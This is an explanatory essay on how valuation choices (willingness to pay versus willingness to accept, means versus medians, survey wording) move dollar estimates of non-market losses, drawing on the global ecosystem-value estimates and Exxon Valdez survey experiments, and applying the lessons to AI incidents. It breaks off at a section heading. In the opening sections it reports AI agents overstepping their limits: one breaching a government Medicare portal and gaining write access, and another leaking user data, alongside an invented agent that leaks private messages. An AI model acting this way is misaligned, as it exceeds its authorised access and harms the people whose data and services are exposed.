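# How Method Choices Move Dollar Estimates of Non-Market Losses, and What Follows for Pricing AI Damages

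## What is a non-market loss, and how does it get a dollar figure?

A non-market loss is the loss of something people value but do not buy or sell, so it has no market price. The textbook example is a dead coral reef, but a leaked medical secret also counts, as does a day when nobody can renew a licence because the government's website is down. Economists have estimated the dollar value of such losses for decades, mostly for the environment, where the best-known estimates are totals for all the world's ecosystems. Courts use these estimates to set damages, and regulators use them to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. Similar estimates are now needed for AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system harms people, property or institutions.

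In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent working for a software contractor gets into the network of a state licensing office. It copies the private messages of 100,000 people to a public web address and corrupts the licensing portal, which stays down for three days. Both parts of this incident resemble reported events. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, describes how an OpenAI agent, sent to find figures on Australia's medicine spending, broke into a Medicare statistics portal and gained the ability to write files to the server. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the AI service 302.ai left 17.6 million files in open storage, including more than 144,000 logs of AI chats containing personal information,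 though nobody has confirmed malicious access.

In the invented case, the office pays engineers to rebuild the portal and loses three days of fees. Those losses are already in dollars, but others have no market price. Strangers can now read what 100,000 people wrote in confidence, and some of those people lie awake over it. Applicants waste hours on the phone or in a queue. Some of them stop trusting the office with anything, which may be the largest loss and is surely the hardest to measure.

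The boundary between market and non-market losses is a bit blurry. An anxious person may pay a therapist, and a lost hour can be valued at a wage. Most valuation methods find a related market of this kind and infer from people's spending there what the unpriced thing is worth to them.

### The methods

What economists usually want to measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get or keep something. They have several ways of getting at it, or at a stand-in for it:

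- Market prices. The rebuilt portal costs what the engineers charge.
- Replacement or avoided cost. While the portal is down, the office could hire clerks to process licences by hand, and their wages stand in for the value of the portal.
- Inference from behaviour. If homes beside a clear lake sell for more than similar homes beside a murky one, the difference is a price for clear water. If people drive two hours to a beach, the trip is worth at least the petrol and the time.
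- Stated-preference surveys. Researchers ask people what they would pay each year for a guarantee that nobody will leak their messages.
- Value transfer. An analyst takes a dollar figure per person from a study of a hospital leak and applies it to the licensing office, where nobody has measured anything.

Each method has its own weakness. Replacement cost measures the price of a substitute, which nobody may have been willing to pay. The United Nations' handbook for government statisticians, *Valuation of Ecosystem Services and Ecosystem Assets* (2022), warns about a related shortcut, valuing an ecosystem at the cost of restoring it. That method makes the benefit of any restoration equal its cost by definition, so the figure cannot help anyone decide whether to restore.

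Estimates inferred from behaviour rest on money people really spent, but people can only react to what they know about. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024) give the example of groundwater contamination from leaking underground tanks. Homeowners have trouble detecting it, so house prices may not reflect it. Similarly, people can't react to a leak of chat logs that never makes the news. When people do spend money to avoid a danger, they act on the risk they perceive, and they tend to overestimate risks that are very small or unfamiliar. For harm to health, analysts often use the cost of illness instead, meaning treatment plus lost earnings. This leaves out the suffering itself, so the EPA treats it as generally a lower bound on willingness to pay. The gap between the two varies too much from one illness to another for a standard multiplier to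 correct it.

Surveys are the only method that measures non-use value, the value people place on things they never visit or use. Economists argue about surveys more than any other method because the answers are hypothetical and can change depending on how the question is asked. The White House budget office tells US agencies to prefer evidence from actual choices, other things being equal.

How much this matters is clear from Chesapeake Bay on the US east coast, where the EPA valued a single clean-up plan in five ways:

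| Method | What it covers | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | Clearer water near waterfront homes | 14 to 56 |
| Seafood market model | Larger harvests, for consumers | 14.2 |
| Fishing-trip model | Recreational anglers | 5.7 to 67.6 |
| Other recreation model | Other outdoor visits | 120 to 321 |
| Stated-preference survey | Use and non-use value of the bay and nearby lakes | 4,470 to 7,790 |

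The rows measure different parts of the benefit, so the whole range should not be read as disagreement. The parts also overlap, and the EPA says not to add them. Even adding the top of every range in the first four rows would give only about $459 million, roughly a tenth of the survey's low end. Much of the survey total comes from the lakes and from non-use value, so most of the final number depends on whether one runs the survey and accepts its results. An economist who valued a data leak only by what victims later spend to protect themselves would be using the kind of method in the upper rows of the table.

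Value transfer inherits all these problems and adds its own. The usual adjustment is for income:

WTP at the new site = WTP at the studied site × (income at new site ÷ income at studied site)^e

Here WTP is willingness to pay and e is its income elasticity, which measures how strongly it rises with income. A $50 figure carried to a place where people earn half as much becomes $25 if e is 1, and about $35 if e is 0.5. Researchers can test a transfer by running an original study at the new site and comparing the two figures. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* reports that a review by Kaul and colleagues of more than 1,000 such comparisons found an average error of about 40%, with extreme outliers removed. That seems tolerable for many purposes, though the outliers are the cases to worry about. The tests also come from environmental goods that economists have studied for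 decades, and there is no obvious reason to expect transfers to be as accurate for private messages.

### One demand curve, several totals

Even with perfect data, "the value" of a thing can mean several different sums. Suppose the licensing portal charges $4 a visit. Nobody would use it at $10, and each dollar below that adds 1,000 visits a day. Demand is then a straight line, visits = 1,000 × (10 − fee), which gives 6,000 visits a day at $4.

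Exchange value, the figure that national accounts record, is price times quantity, which here is $4 × 6,000, or $24,000 a day. But visitors would have paid anywhere from $4 to almost $10. Consumer surplus is the total amount buyers would have paid beyond what they did pay. Here it is the area of the triangle between this demand line and the $4 price, ½ × $6 × 6,000, or $18,000 a day. Adding exchange value and consumer surplus gives total willingness to pay, $42,000 a day.

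When the portal goes down, users are worse off by $18,000 a day, since they keep their $4 fees, and the office is worse off by $24,000, less whatever it saves on running costs. Which sum counts as the loss depends on whose loss is being measured. If the portal were free, as many public services are, its 10,000 visits a day would generate a consumer surplus of $50,000 but an exchange value of zero. National accountants avoid the zero by valuing the service at what it costs to produce, which gives a third figure.

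Willingness to accept is the least a person would take in return for losing something. For an improvement, it is measured as if the person already has it, whereas willingness to pay is measured as if they don't. The EPA notes that economists generally expect the two to be close when the sums are small relative to a household's wealth and substitutes are available. When those conditions don't hold, the gap can be very large. The United Nations handbook cites a review by Horowitz and McConnell in which people wanted about seven times as much to give up the preservation of land as they would have paid to secure it. If portal users wanted only double what they would pay, the loss of the same 6,000 visits in a day would be valued at $84,000. At seven times, it would be $294,000, about twelve times the exchange value.

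The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is partly a choice about rights. Asking what people would pay to keep their messages private treats privacy as something they have to buy, while asking what they would accept as compensation for exposure treats it as something they already owned. For a leak, the second question seems more natural, and it tends to give larger and less stable answers.

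### Quantity, unit value, duration

Whatever the method, the total nearly always comes from the same multiplication:

loss = quantity affected × unit value × duration

If 6,000 applicants a day each lose two hours for three days, the total loss is 36,000 hours. The unit value is the price of an hour. Travel studies most often use a third of the wage, but the EPA notes that estimates run from zero to more than 100% of it. At a wage of $30 an hour, using a third of the wage gives a loss of $360,000, and using the full wage gives $1.08 million. The choice of convention alone can therefore triple the estimate, even when the facts are the same.

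The quantity of harm is often disputed. In the 302.ai case it could be 17.6 million files, 144,000 chat logs, or the number of people who wrote them. When OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, it declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, so the number of people harmed might be 53, or none. Environmental economists have had the same problem. The OECD describes a British decision about taking water from the River Kennet, which a judicial review overturned in a dispute over how many households valued the river without using it, with counts that differed by a factor of 75.

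The choice of unit value can also change an estimate greatly. The United Nations handbook summarises a database of ecosystem studies in which the mean value of food provision is $3,953 per hectare per year and the median is $226, because a few sites are worth far more than the rest. Applying the mean to another site therefore gives a total more than 17 times as large as applying the median.

The duration of a loss depends on when it is counted as over. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal on June 18, 2026, and the company says it discovered this 54 days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) puts the delay before disclosure at three months. It is unclear whether the loss from leaked messages ever ends, since nobody can make a stranger forget them.

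Because the three terms are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. Suppose each term could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If all three are off in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The typical error in the logarithm is therefore √3 times log 3, which makes the total uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in each direction. The high end of the range is then 6.7 squared, or about 45, times the low end.

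The most uncertain term accounts for most of the combined uncertainty. If one term is uncertain by a factor of 10 and two by a factor of 1.5, independent errors combine to a factor of about 10.7, and knowing the two better terms exactly would only reduce that to 10. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a claimant's expert has reason to choose the high option at every step and a defendant's expert the low one, which pushes the combined factor towards 27.

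The formula also wrongly treats every unit as worth the same. The EPA cautions against multiplying by a single value where value does not rise in a straight line with quantity. In the few studies of longer recreation trips, each day is generally worth less than a single-day outing. The harm per hour of an outage could easily rise instead, since an hour without the portal is a nuisance but a third day may lead to somebody losing a job.

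### Four uses, four tolerances

Whether an error of 6.7 is too large depends on what the figure is for. Compensating a victim requires the most accuracy, because the figure has to fit this person and this leak, and any error overcharges the defendant or undercompensates the victim. The OECD reproduces a scale by Brookshire (1992) on which rough values are enough for a first screening of options, while policy decisions and compensation lawsuits need more accuracy. Cooper, Munaretto and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit Transfer and Meta-Analysis in Environmental Litigation*, argue that transferred values are typically not reliable enough for court. They write for a consultancy, Integral Consulting, which may profit if clients commission original studies instead. Still, an average error of 40% is large for a figure that sets what a defendant must pay.

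A damage threshold, the level of harm at which a law's duties begin, requires less precision because errors matter only for estimates near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $100 million. An incident estimated at $5 million stays below it even if the true loss is 6.7 times larger, but one estimated at $40 million could fall on either side. A liability cap, the legal maximum a responsible party must pay, applies to many events, so legislators need a rough idea of how large the bad ones get, not a precise estimate for each.

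An insurer setting premiums needs to be right on average. It can misjudge each of a thousand leaks badly and still charge about the right price if the overestimates and underestimates cancel out in dollars. But if it uses the same unit value for all thousand, and that value is a third of what it should be, the error won't average out.

Someone judging a rule needs to know only whether its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and its estimated benefit is $600 million. If that estimate is 6.7 times too high, the true benefit is about $90 million, which still exceeds the cost. The rule fails if the estimate is 27 times too high, because the true benefit is then only about $22 million.

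## Why did the estimated value of the world's ecosystems more than triple?

*The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, 1997) put the value of everything ecosystems do for people in a year, from pollinating crops to breaking storm waves, at $33 trillion. *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) put it at $125 trillion. Most of the increase came from new unit values, above all for coral reefs and coastal wetlands, which together cover less than half a percent of the Earth's surface. The 2014 team thought that ecosystems had, if anything, deteriorated between the two estimates.

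### Building the $33 trillion

The 1997 estimate is value transfer on the largest possible scale. The team divided the planet into 16 biomes, which are broad types of ecosystem such as tropical forest or open ocean, and listed 17 services that a biome might provide. They collected values from more than 100 studies, did much of the synthesis in a one-week workshop in California, and converted everything to 1994 US dollars per hectare per year. For each biome and service they took an average, then multiplied by area and added up:

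total = sum over all biomes of (area × sum of the biome's unit values)

The largest items for a hectare of coral reef were $3,008 a year for recreation and $2,750 for protection from storms and similar disturbances. Food and a few small items brought the total to $6,075 a year, or about $375 billion for the world's 62 million hectares of reef. Open ocean came to only $252 a hectare, but it covers 33.2 billion hectares, so its estimated value was $8.4 trillion.

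The unit values mix different measures. The team preferred consumer surplus plus producer surplus, which is what suppliers earn above their costs. When a study didn't report both, they used producer surplus alone or, if that was missing, price times quantity. The licensing portal in the previous section shows how far such measures can differ even on one demand curve. When no study existed, they left the entry blank, which in effect counted it as zero, so desert, tundra and ice added nothing to the total.

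Nutrient cycling, the storage and recycling of nitrogen, phosphorus and other elements, accounts for $17 trillion of the $33 trillion, or about half. Multiplying its value per hectare by the area of each ecosystem gives $3.8 to $3.9 trillion each for estuaries, seagrass beds, the continental shelf and the open ocean, although the open ocean is more than 180 times the size of all the estuaries. Separate studies would be unlikely to produce four nearly equal totals. Somebody probably divided up a single global sum, in which case the values per hectare were calculated from that sum rather than from measurements of each ecosystem.

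The low end of the published range, $16 trillion, is the average estimate without nutrient cycling. The high end, $54 trillion, uses the high end of every range the team found and also values desert, tundra and ice as if they were average rangeland. The published range is therefore not a confidence interval, though it is easy to mistake for one. Costanza and colleagues thought the range was not huge and that other sources of uncertainty were much more critical. They were right about the other sources, since the 2014 estimate is about $90 trillion in the same prices, far above the top of the range.

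They also checked their total against two others. A model of flows between ecological and economic sectors, using data from about 1970, gave $34 trillion in 1994 dollars, with 65% of it from the sea, compared with 63% in the new estimate. The results agree closely, but Costanza had co-written the earlier work, so the check was not fully independent. The other, by Alexander and colleagues, gave $3.4 to $17.6 trillion, on the assumption that ecosystems can be worth no more than their effect on marketed output.

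### Larger than the world economy?

The 1997 abstract compared the $33 trillion with a world gross national product (GNP) of about $18 trillion, and the text gave the ratio as 1.8. In a footnote to their reply to critics, *The value of ecosystem services*, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1998) said they had mistakenly used a 1987 GNP figure and that the 1994 value was more like $25 trillion, which lowers the ratio to 1.3. By one account, the economist David Pearce put GNP nearer $28 trillion, which gives 1.2. The 2014 team restated both figures in 2007 dollars, with the 1997 ecosystem total at $45.9 trillion and world output that year at $46.3 trillion, a ratio of 0.99.

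So the same ecosystem estimate can be nearly twice the size of the world economy or slightly smaller than it. Even the corrected figures are hard to reconcile. Dividing $46.3 trillion by the 2014 paper's inflation factor, 1.38, gives $33.6 trillion, well above both $25 trillion and $28 trillion. Three more years of economic growth explain part of the gap, and different ways of converting national currencies into dollars may explain the rest.

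Costanza and colleagues say the mistake did not change any of their analyses or conclusions. It did not affect the $33 trillion estimate or their looser claim that ecosystem services are of the same order of magnitude as GNP, but it did affect the ratio of 1.8. It also hides a later increase. On the 2014 team's figures, ecosystems were worth 1.7 times world output in 2011 ($124.8 trillion against $75.2 trillion), which is close to the published 1.8. Using the 2014 team's figures for both years, the ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.7.

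### Taking the increase apart

Going from $33 trillion to $125 trillion looks like an increase of 3.8 times, but the two figures are in different prices. Some of the gap is just inflation. In 2007 dollars the increase is from $45.9 trillion to $124.8 trillion, or 2.7 times. Costanza and colleagues then separated the effect of new unit values from the effect of changes in area, which allows a simple cross-tabulation (trillions of 2007 dollars a year):

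| | 1997 unit values | 2011 unit values |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 areas | 45.9 | 145.0 |
| 2011 areas | 41.6 | 124.8 |
| Effect of the change in areas | −4.3 | −20.2 |

Changing only the unit values, as in the top row, multiplies the total by 3.2, while changing only the areas, as in each column, lowers it. "More than triple" therefore describes the effect of the unit values alone, and the change in areas then reduces that higher total by about 14%.

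Two biomes, coral reefs and tidal marsh/mangrove, produced about half of the rise from $45.9 trillion to $145.0 trillion, though they covered only 0.44% of the total area. The value of a hectare of coral reef rose from $8,384 to $352,249 a year, and that of a hectare of tidal marsh or mangrove from $13,786 to $193,843. With areas held at 1997 levels, these increases account for about $21 trillion and $30 trillion of the $99 trillion rise.

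The two increases have different causes. More than half of the rise for reefs comes from services with no value listed in the 1997 table, mainly erosion control, which went from blank to $153,214 a hectare. Increases like this are expected as researchers fill in gaps. For marshes and mangroves, about 85% of the rise comes from revising the value of waste treatment from $9,240 to $162,125 a hectare. At 2011 areas, waste treatment by marshes and mangroves is worth about $21 trillion a year, a sixth of the global total.

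The estimated loss from a data leak could change in the same way. Suppose a leak exposes a million records, of which 4,000 are notes from therapy sessions. If an analyst values an ordinary record at $20 and a therapy note at $250, the loss is $20.9 million. If a new survey puts the therapy note at $10,000, the loss rises to $59.9 million, almost three times as much, although the value of only 0.4% of the records has changed.

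The make-up of the ecosystem total changed even more than its size. Nutrient cycling fell from $23.6 trillion to $11.1 trillion in 2007 dollars, and from half of the total to about 9%. Waste treatment rose from $3.1 trillion to $22.6 trillion, recreation from $1.1 trillion to $20.6 trillion, and erosion control from $0.8 trillion to $16.2 trillion. The sea's share dropped from 63% to 40%, so it no longer matched the earlier model. These shifts make it hard to see the 2014 figure as a more precise estimate of the same quantity as the 1997 figure.

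Costanza and colleagues could not separate the effect of better valuation studies from real changes in the benefits a hectare provides. They attributed most of the increase to more comprehensive studies, because the world's population had grown by only about a fifth and ecosystems were, if anything, more stressed. In 1997 they had expected more research to raise the total. That was almost certain for blank entries, because a blank counts as zero and any positive estimate raises it. The prediction gives weaker support to the new figure for waste treatment in marshes. Pendleton, Thebaud and colleagues (2016), in *Has the value of global marine and coastal ecosystem services changed?*, examined the reasons given for the higher values, rejected them, and judged the data insufficient for a rigorous global estimate of marine services.

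The team's 1998 reply plotted the 1997 unit values against net primary production, the amount of solar energy that plants in each biome capture. Apart from lakes and rivers, the two were closely correlated within land and sea separately, with an R² of 0.98. This pattern does not hold with the 2011 values. Reefs have half the primary production of seagrass and algae beds. In 1997 they had about a third of the beds' value per hectare, but with the 2011 values they have twelve times as much. One could fairly answer that storm protection and tourism have little to do with plant growth, but that would mean the earlier correlation was never much evidence for the values.

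### One loss at two prices

The bottom row of the table matters most for estimating damages. It shows the annual loss from changes in land and sea cover between 1997 and 2011, calculated with both sets of unit values. The loss is $4.3 trillion a year at the old unit values and $20.2 trillion at the new ones. The damage estimate is more sensitive to the choice of unit values than the total is, since switching to the new values multiplies the loss by 4.7 and the total by 3.2.

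The formula shows why:

net loss = sum over all biomes of (unit value × area lost) − sum over all biomes of (unit value × area gained)

The total weights each biome's unit value by the area that exists, while the loss weights it by the area that has disappeared, so a tiny biome can dominate the loss if a lot of it disappears. Gains in other biomes also offset the losses, and the difference can change a lot when either the gains or the losses are revised.

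Even the ranking of losses depends on the unit values used. At 1997 values, the loss of swamps and floodplains was the most expensive, at $2.8 trillion a year, while the loss of reefs cost $0.3 trillion. At 2011 values, reefs come first, at $11.9 trillion, followed by tidal marshes and mangroves at $7.2 trillion. Those two categories make up just under 95% of the net loss, and Pendleton and colleagues attribute the same share to the revised marine values. Without reefs, tidal marshes and mangroves, the 2011 values give a smaller loss than the 1997 values, about $1 trillion instead of $3.5 trillion.

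The choice of unit values determines whether marine ecosystems show a loss or a gain. Their estimated annual value fell by $10.9 trillion with the 2011 unit values but rose by $0.6 trillion with the 1997 values, even though the recorded area of coral reef fell by more than half. The recorded area of seagrass and algae beds rose over the same period, and in the 1997 table a hectare of seagrass was worth three times as much as a hectare of reef.

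Costanza and colleagues think $20.2 trillion is the better approximation because the newer unit values cover more services, and they consider it conservative because the surviving hectares have probably deteriorated too. They may be right, but the two ends of the loss given in their abstract, "$4.3–20.2 trillion/yr", come from two generations of valuation studies. The range is therefore not a margin of error, and the next generation of studies could produce an estimate outside it.

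### Did the reefs shrink?

The recorded area of reefs fell from 62 million to 28 million hectares in 14 years, a drop of 55%. Multiplying that drop by a large unit value makes sense only if the reefs were really lost.

Two published estimates of coral reef decline do not fit a 55% fall in area over 14 years. *Global decline in capacity of coral reefs to provide ecosystem services* (2021) reports that living coral cover has halved since the 1950s. That halving took more than half a century, and it measures live coral, not reef area. A reef whose corals have mostly died has lost much of its value but can still occupy the same hectares. Barbier (2011), in *The value of estuarine and coastal ecosystem services*, put the share of the world's reefs lost or degraded at 30%, which includes reefs that are damaged but still there.

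Some of the changes in area look suspicious. Reefs lost 34 million hectares, and seagrass and algae beds gained exactly 34 million, so total coastal area stayed the same. Algae do overgrow dead reefs, but an exact match suggests that the team kept the coastal total fixed and assigned the difference to seagrass and algae beds. In its supporting material, the team cites an atlas of coral reefs as one of its sources for area and concedes that some of the differences undoubtedly come from better mapping and classification. It calls the fall in tundra from 743 million to 433 million hectares, for instance, "probably a classification issue". For cities, the team had three data sets, with 31, 65 and 352 million hectares, and chose the last because it showed a modest increase over the 1997 figure.

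Some of the fall in reef area was probably real, but most of it probably came from a change in mapping. If the areas of reef and seagrass had not changed, the loss at 2011 unit values would be about $9.4 trillion a year, less than half of the published $20.2 trillion. At 1997 values it would be $4.9 trillion. So about half of the published figure depends on the recorded loss of 34 million hectares of reef.

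### Means and medians

The 2014 unit values are means, and for coastal wetlands the mean is far above the typical estimate. The team had 139 estimates for this biome. Adding up the lowest estimate for each service gives $300 a hectare, and adding up the highest gives $887,828, almost 3,000 times as much. The summed means come to $193,845, about 16 times the summed medians of $12,163. The gap is much smaller for reefs, where the means sum to $352,915 and the medians to $197,900.

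Replacing the mean with the median for coastal wetlands alone has these effects (trillions of 2007 dollars a year):

| | With the mean | With the median |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland value, 1997 areas | 32.0 | 2.0 |
| World total, 1997 areas | 145.0 | 115.0 |
| World total, 2011 areas | 124.8 | 101.6 |
| Net loss from the change in areas | 20.2 | 13.5 |

Using the medians for reefs as well would bring the loss down to about $8 trillion. Two choices that are easy to defend, using the median for coastal wetlands and assuming that reefs and seagrass had kept their area, would instead give about $2.7 trillion. This is less than a seventh of the $20.2 trillion and below even the estimate at 1997 unit values.

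The mean is still the right statistic for estimating a total, provided that the studied sites are a fair sample. Suppose there are five marshes of one hectare each. If four are worth $1,000 a year each and the fifth, which shields a city from storms, is worth $96,000, together they are worth $100,000 a year. Multiplying the mean, $20,000, by five gives that total, while multiplying the median, $1,000, by five gives only $5,000.

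The studied sites probably aren't representative, because researchers have more reason to study the marsh beside the city than the four others. If they study that one and one of the rest, the mean is $48,500 and the estimate for all five is $242,500, more than double the true value. The sum of the medians for separate services is also hard to interpret, because it generally isn't the median of the sum. We can say only that the mean overstates the total if studies cluster at valuable sites, and that the median probably understates it. For coastal wetlands, the mean and median differ by a factor of 16.

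With enough studies, an analyst can do better than either by modelling how value depends on the site. De Groot and colleagues, whose database supplied most of the 2014 unit values, tried this for inland wetlands and explained about 44% of the variation with sixteen variables. The estimates varied with wetland size, national income and the presence of other wetlands nearby, as one would hope, but also with the valuation method. Inland wetlands had 168 estimates, the most of any biome, while the open ocean, which covers almost two-thirds of the Earth's surface, had 14. For most biomes, the 2014 team saw no alternative to global averages.

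### Whether to add it up at all

Many economists objected to estimating a global total at all, and better data would not have satisfied them. In 1998 the journal *Ecological Economics* held a forum on the $33 trillion estimate, and Toman (1998) contributed an article called *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. A group of ecologists and economists who met that September also thought a global total was unhelpful. As one participant explained in Times Higher Education, people cannot live without the Earth, so its value is infinite or undefinable. Valuation is useful when applied to the predicted consequences of a possible policy.

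Costanza and colleagues had already agreed in 1997 that the total value of ecosystems is infinite. They meant their figure as the marginal value of a hectare, what one more or one fewer is worth today, multiplied by the number of hectares. Critics in the forum questioned whether marginal values can be added up to a global total. The reply was that national accounts do the same when they multiply the price of wheat by the quantity, and nobody treats the result as the total value of having food.

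This is a good reply, but it limits what the figure can be used for. If half of the world's food disappeared, the damage would be far more than half of agriculture's share of GDP, because the remaining food would become much more valuable. Similarly, a constant value per hectare is reasonable for the loss of a few hectares of reef but doubtful for the loss of half the world's reefs. Using a constant value for such a large loss tends to understate the damage, while the problems with sampling and mapping tend to overstate it.

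Another objection, made by Ayres in the forum, is that the value of ecosystem services cannot exceed GNP, since people can't pay more than they earn. Costanza and colleagues answered by imagining two planets, identical except that people on one pay the full marginal value of every ecosystem service, while people on the other, which resembles Earth, pay nothing for them. The value of the services can't exceed GNP on the first planet, where incomes and GNP include them, but it can on the second, where GNP leaves them out. In 2014 the team added that not all of its unit values come from willingness to pay, and that the total is an accounting measure built on "virtual" prices and incomes.

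The reply keeps the total from being contradictory, but the total still isn't an amount that people would or could pay, because willingness to pay is limited by real income and the total may exceed all of it. It also isn't what ecosystems would earn if all their services were priced, because the unit values come from studies done in the actual economy, which lacks those prices. Virtual income is therefore of little use to a court or legislature, which needs a sum that somebody can actually pay.

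The philosopher Mark Sagoff objected from the opposite direction, arguing that markets already give ecosystem services efficient prices, and that the price is often zero because the service is "too cheap to meter". This seems right for something like breathable air, where one more unit is worth little to anyone. It is much less convincing for a marsh that protects a city from floods, where the price is zero because nobody can charge for the protection, even though it prevents costly damage.

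The most practical defence came in 2014, when Costanza and colleagues described the 1997 estimate as "clearly an awareness raising exercise" and listed the precision that various uses require. Low precision is enough to raise awareness, national accounts need medium precision, and analysing a specific policy or paying for ecosystem services needs medium to high. By that standard, a threefold or fourfold spread is tolerable for a global total. But the 1997 paper also named project appraisal, in which officials weigh lost services against a project's benefits, as an important use of the estimates.

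Nearly every figure so far supports the conclusion that ecosystem services are large, which takes little precision to show. Showing that they are larger than the economy takes more precision than these figures have, since correcting one GNP figure can reverse the comparison, and pricing a particular loss takes even more.

### Other global figures

The 2014 team expected more sophisticated methods to give still larger totals. Their example was GUMBO, a computer model of the whole Earth system that simulates how 11 ecosystem services interact with technology, production and human welfare. In the model, ecosystem services in 2000 were worth about 4.5 times world output. The team scaled this to 2011 output and got $347 trillion a year, almost three times their own estimate. (4.5 times $75.2 trillion is $338 trillion, so the printed ratio is presumably rounded.) The scaling assumes that the value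 of ecosystems grew in step with the economy, which is hard to reconcile with the decline the paper describes. A dynamic model can represent tipping points, which multiplying areas by unit values cannot, but its valuation depends on many more assumptions.

The GUMBO figure is about 74 times the low end of Alexander and colleagues' range, which is about $4.7 trillion in 2007 dollars. The low figure counts only what ecosystems add to marketed output, while the high one tries to count their whole contribution to human welfare. Little of the gap reflects disagreement about forests or reefs.

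Costanza (2020) argues for valuing ecosystems against three goals together: efficient allocation, fair distribution and a sustainable scale for the economy. Willingness to pay addresses only efficiency, and it gives more weight to people with more money, so there is a reasonable case for including the other two. But someone then has to decide how much efficiency to trade for fairness, and that choice could change the total as much as any of the choices above.

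Official statisticians have instead narrowed what they measure. The United Nations' system of ecosystem accounts uses exchange values so that its figures can be compared with GDP. Gross ecosystem product, a measure developed in China, is likewise an annual total for a region's ecosystem services, meant to be reported alongside its GDP. Exchange values leave out consumer surplus, which the 1997 team included wherever they could, so a country's account may be far below its share of the $125 trillion even if both are calculated correctly. A common accounting rule makes figures from different places easier to compare, but it helps less with skewed data, because someone still has to choose between the mean and the median.

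## How much do survey-based values depend on how the question is asked?

Exchange values leave out non-use value, which only surveys measure. Most of these surveys use contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a change the government might make and ask people what it is worth to them. The wording of the question, the list of prices and the calculations applied to the responses can each change the estimate several-fold.

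### One survey, step by step

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Exxon paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test how accurate contingent valuation is. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes two experiments at shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Exxon stood to benefit if the method proved inaccurate, but the team published its raw counts, so anyone can check the calculations.

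In the oil spill experiment, respondents read a scenario in which a national policy, on top of existing rules, would reduce the environmental effects of spills. Some read about a plan for small spills only (under 50,000 gallons), and others read about a plan for all spills. The team chose the place and the policy so that non-use value would make up most of the total value.

A survey also has to say how people would pay. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, recommends a compulsory payment, such as a tax or a utility bill. If payment is voluntary, anyone who wants the plan has a reason to promise money in the survey so that the fundraising goes ahead, and then let others pay.

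Then the team had to choose prices. They tried an open question, "what is the most you would pay?", on 77 people and used the answers to pick six annual sums between $10 and $1,000. In the main survey, each person in the yes-or-no group saw one of the six at random, while a separate group got the open question. The team expected almost everyone to refuse $1,000. For the all-spills plan, 38% accepted it:

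| Annual payment | Said yes to this sum | Open answer was at least this sum |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 68% |
| $25 | 66% | 48% |
| $50 | 57% | 56% |
| $100 | 49% | 38% |
| $250 | 36% | 12% |
| $1,000 | 38% | 2% |

(For the last column, the team matched each open answer with one of the six sums at random. Each row therefore covers different people, which is why the shares jump about a little.)

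The two formats give matching results at $10 but very different ones at $1,000. The team's fitted averages are $81 a year for the open question and $354 for the yes-or-no question, which is 4.4 times as much. Desvousges and colleagues find it implausible that so many people would pay about 3% of their household income every year, and suspect that respondents take the offered sum as a hint about what the plan is worth. Carson argues that the two formats give people different incentives, so even perfectly rational respondents should answer them differently. Both explanations may be right, but neither gives an analyst the true figure. The comparison is also imperfect because the team excluded 32% of the open answers and only 2% of the yes-or-no answers.

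### From answers to an average

A yes-or-no answer gives only a limit on what one person would pay, so the analyst has to work out the average from the whole pattern. The simplest way counts people only for sums they are known to accept:

mean ≥ sum over all prices of (share saying yes × increase from the previous price)

This calculation gives $388 a year for the yes-or-no column above. The last two shares are averaged because support should not rise with the price. The last step, from $250 to $1,000, adds $278, so almost three-quarters of the result depends on people agreeing to pay $1,000, a price the team had included to find out where everyone stops agreeing. Without the $1,000 question, the same calculation gives $109.

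Other ways of averaging the same answers spread the results further. The median and the two lower bounds here follow from the counts, and the rest are the team's own estimates:

| Method, all-spills plan | $ a year |
|---|---|
| Median, read off between $50 and $100 | about 91 |
| Lower bound, without the $1,000 question | 109 |
| Bell-curve model, without the $1,000 question | 125 |
| Bell-curve model, all prices | 354 |
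| Lower bound, all prices | 388 |
| Model using the logarithm of the price, cut off at $1,000 | 411 |
| The same model, cut off at each person's income | 6,758 |

The last figure is 74 times the first. It is somewhat contrived, since it allows for some people giving up their entire income to reduce oil spills. Without it, the largest figure is still 4.5 times the smallest, and a competent economist could defend the method behind every remaining row.

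The median and the mean also measure different things. The median is roughly the highest tax that a majority would vote for. The mean is the right figure for compensation, as it was for the marshes, but it is also the one that depends on the $1,000 question. Small samples make this worse. About 65 people got each price in the table, and *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that chance differences in who gets which price can by themselves shift an estimate surprisingly far.

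The final step is to multiply by a population. If 10 million households count, the bell-curve estimate with all prices comes to $3.5 billion a year and the median to $0.9 billion. If only the 1 million households nearest the coast count, both totals fall by a factor of ten. The survey can show whether distant households say they care, but somebody else has to decide whether their losses qualify for compensation. In the River Kennet dispute, the rival household counts differed by a factor of 75, more than anything in the table above. The analyst also has to decide how to count people who refuse the interview. When 40% of those approached take part, assuming that the rest feel the same gives a total 2.5 times as large as assuming that they value the plan at zero.

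### 2,000 birds or 200,000

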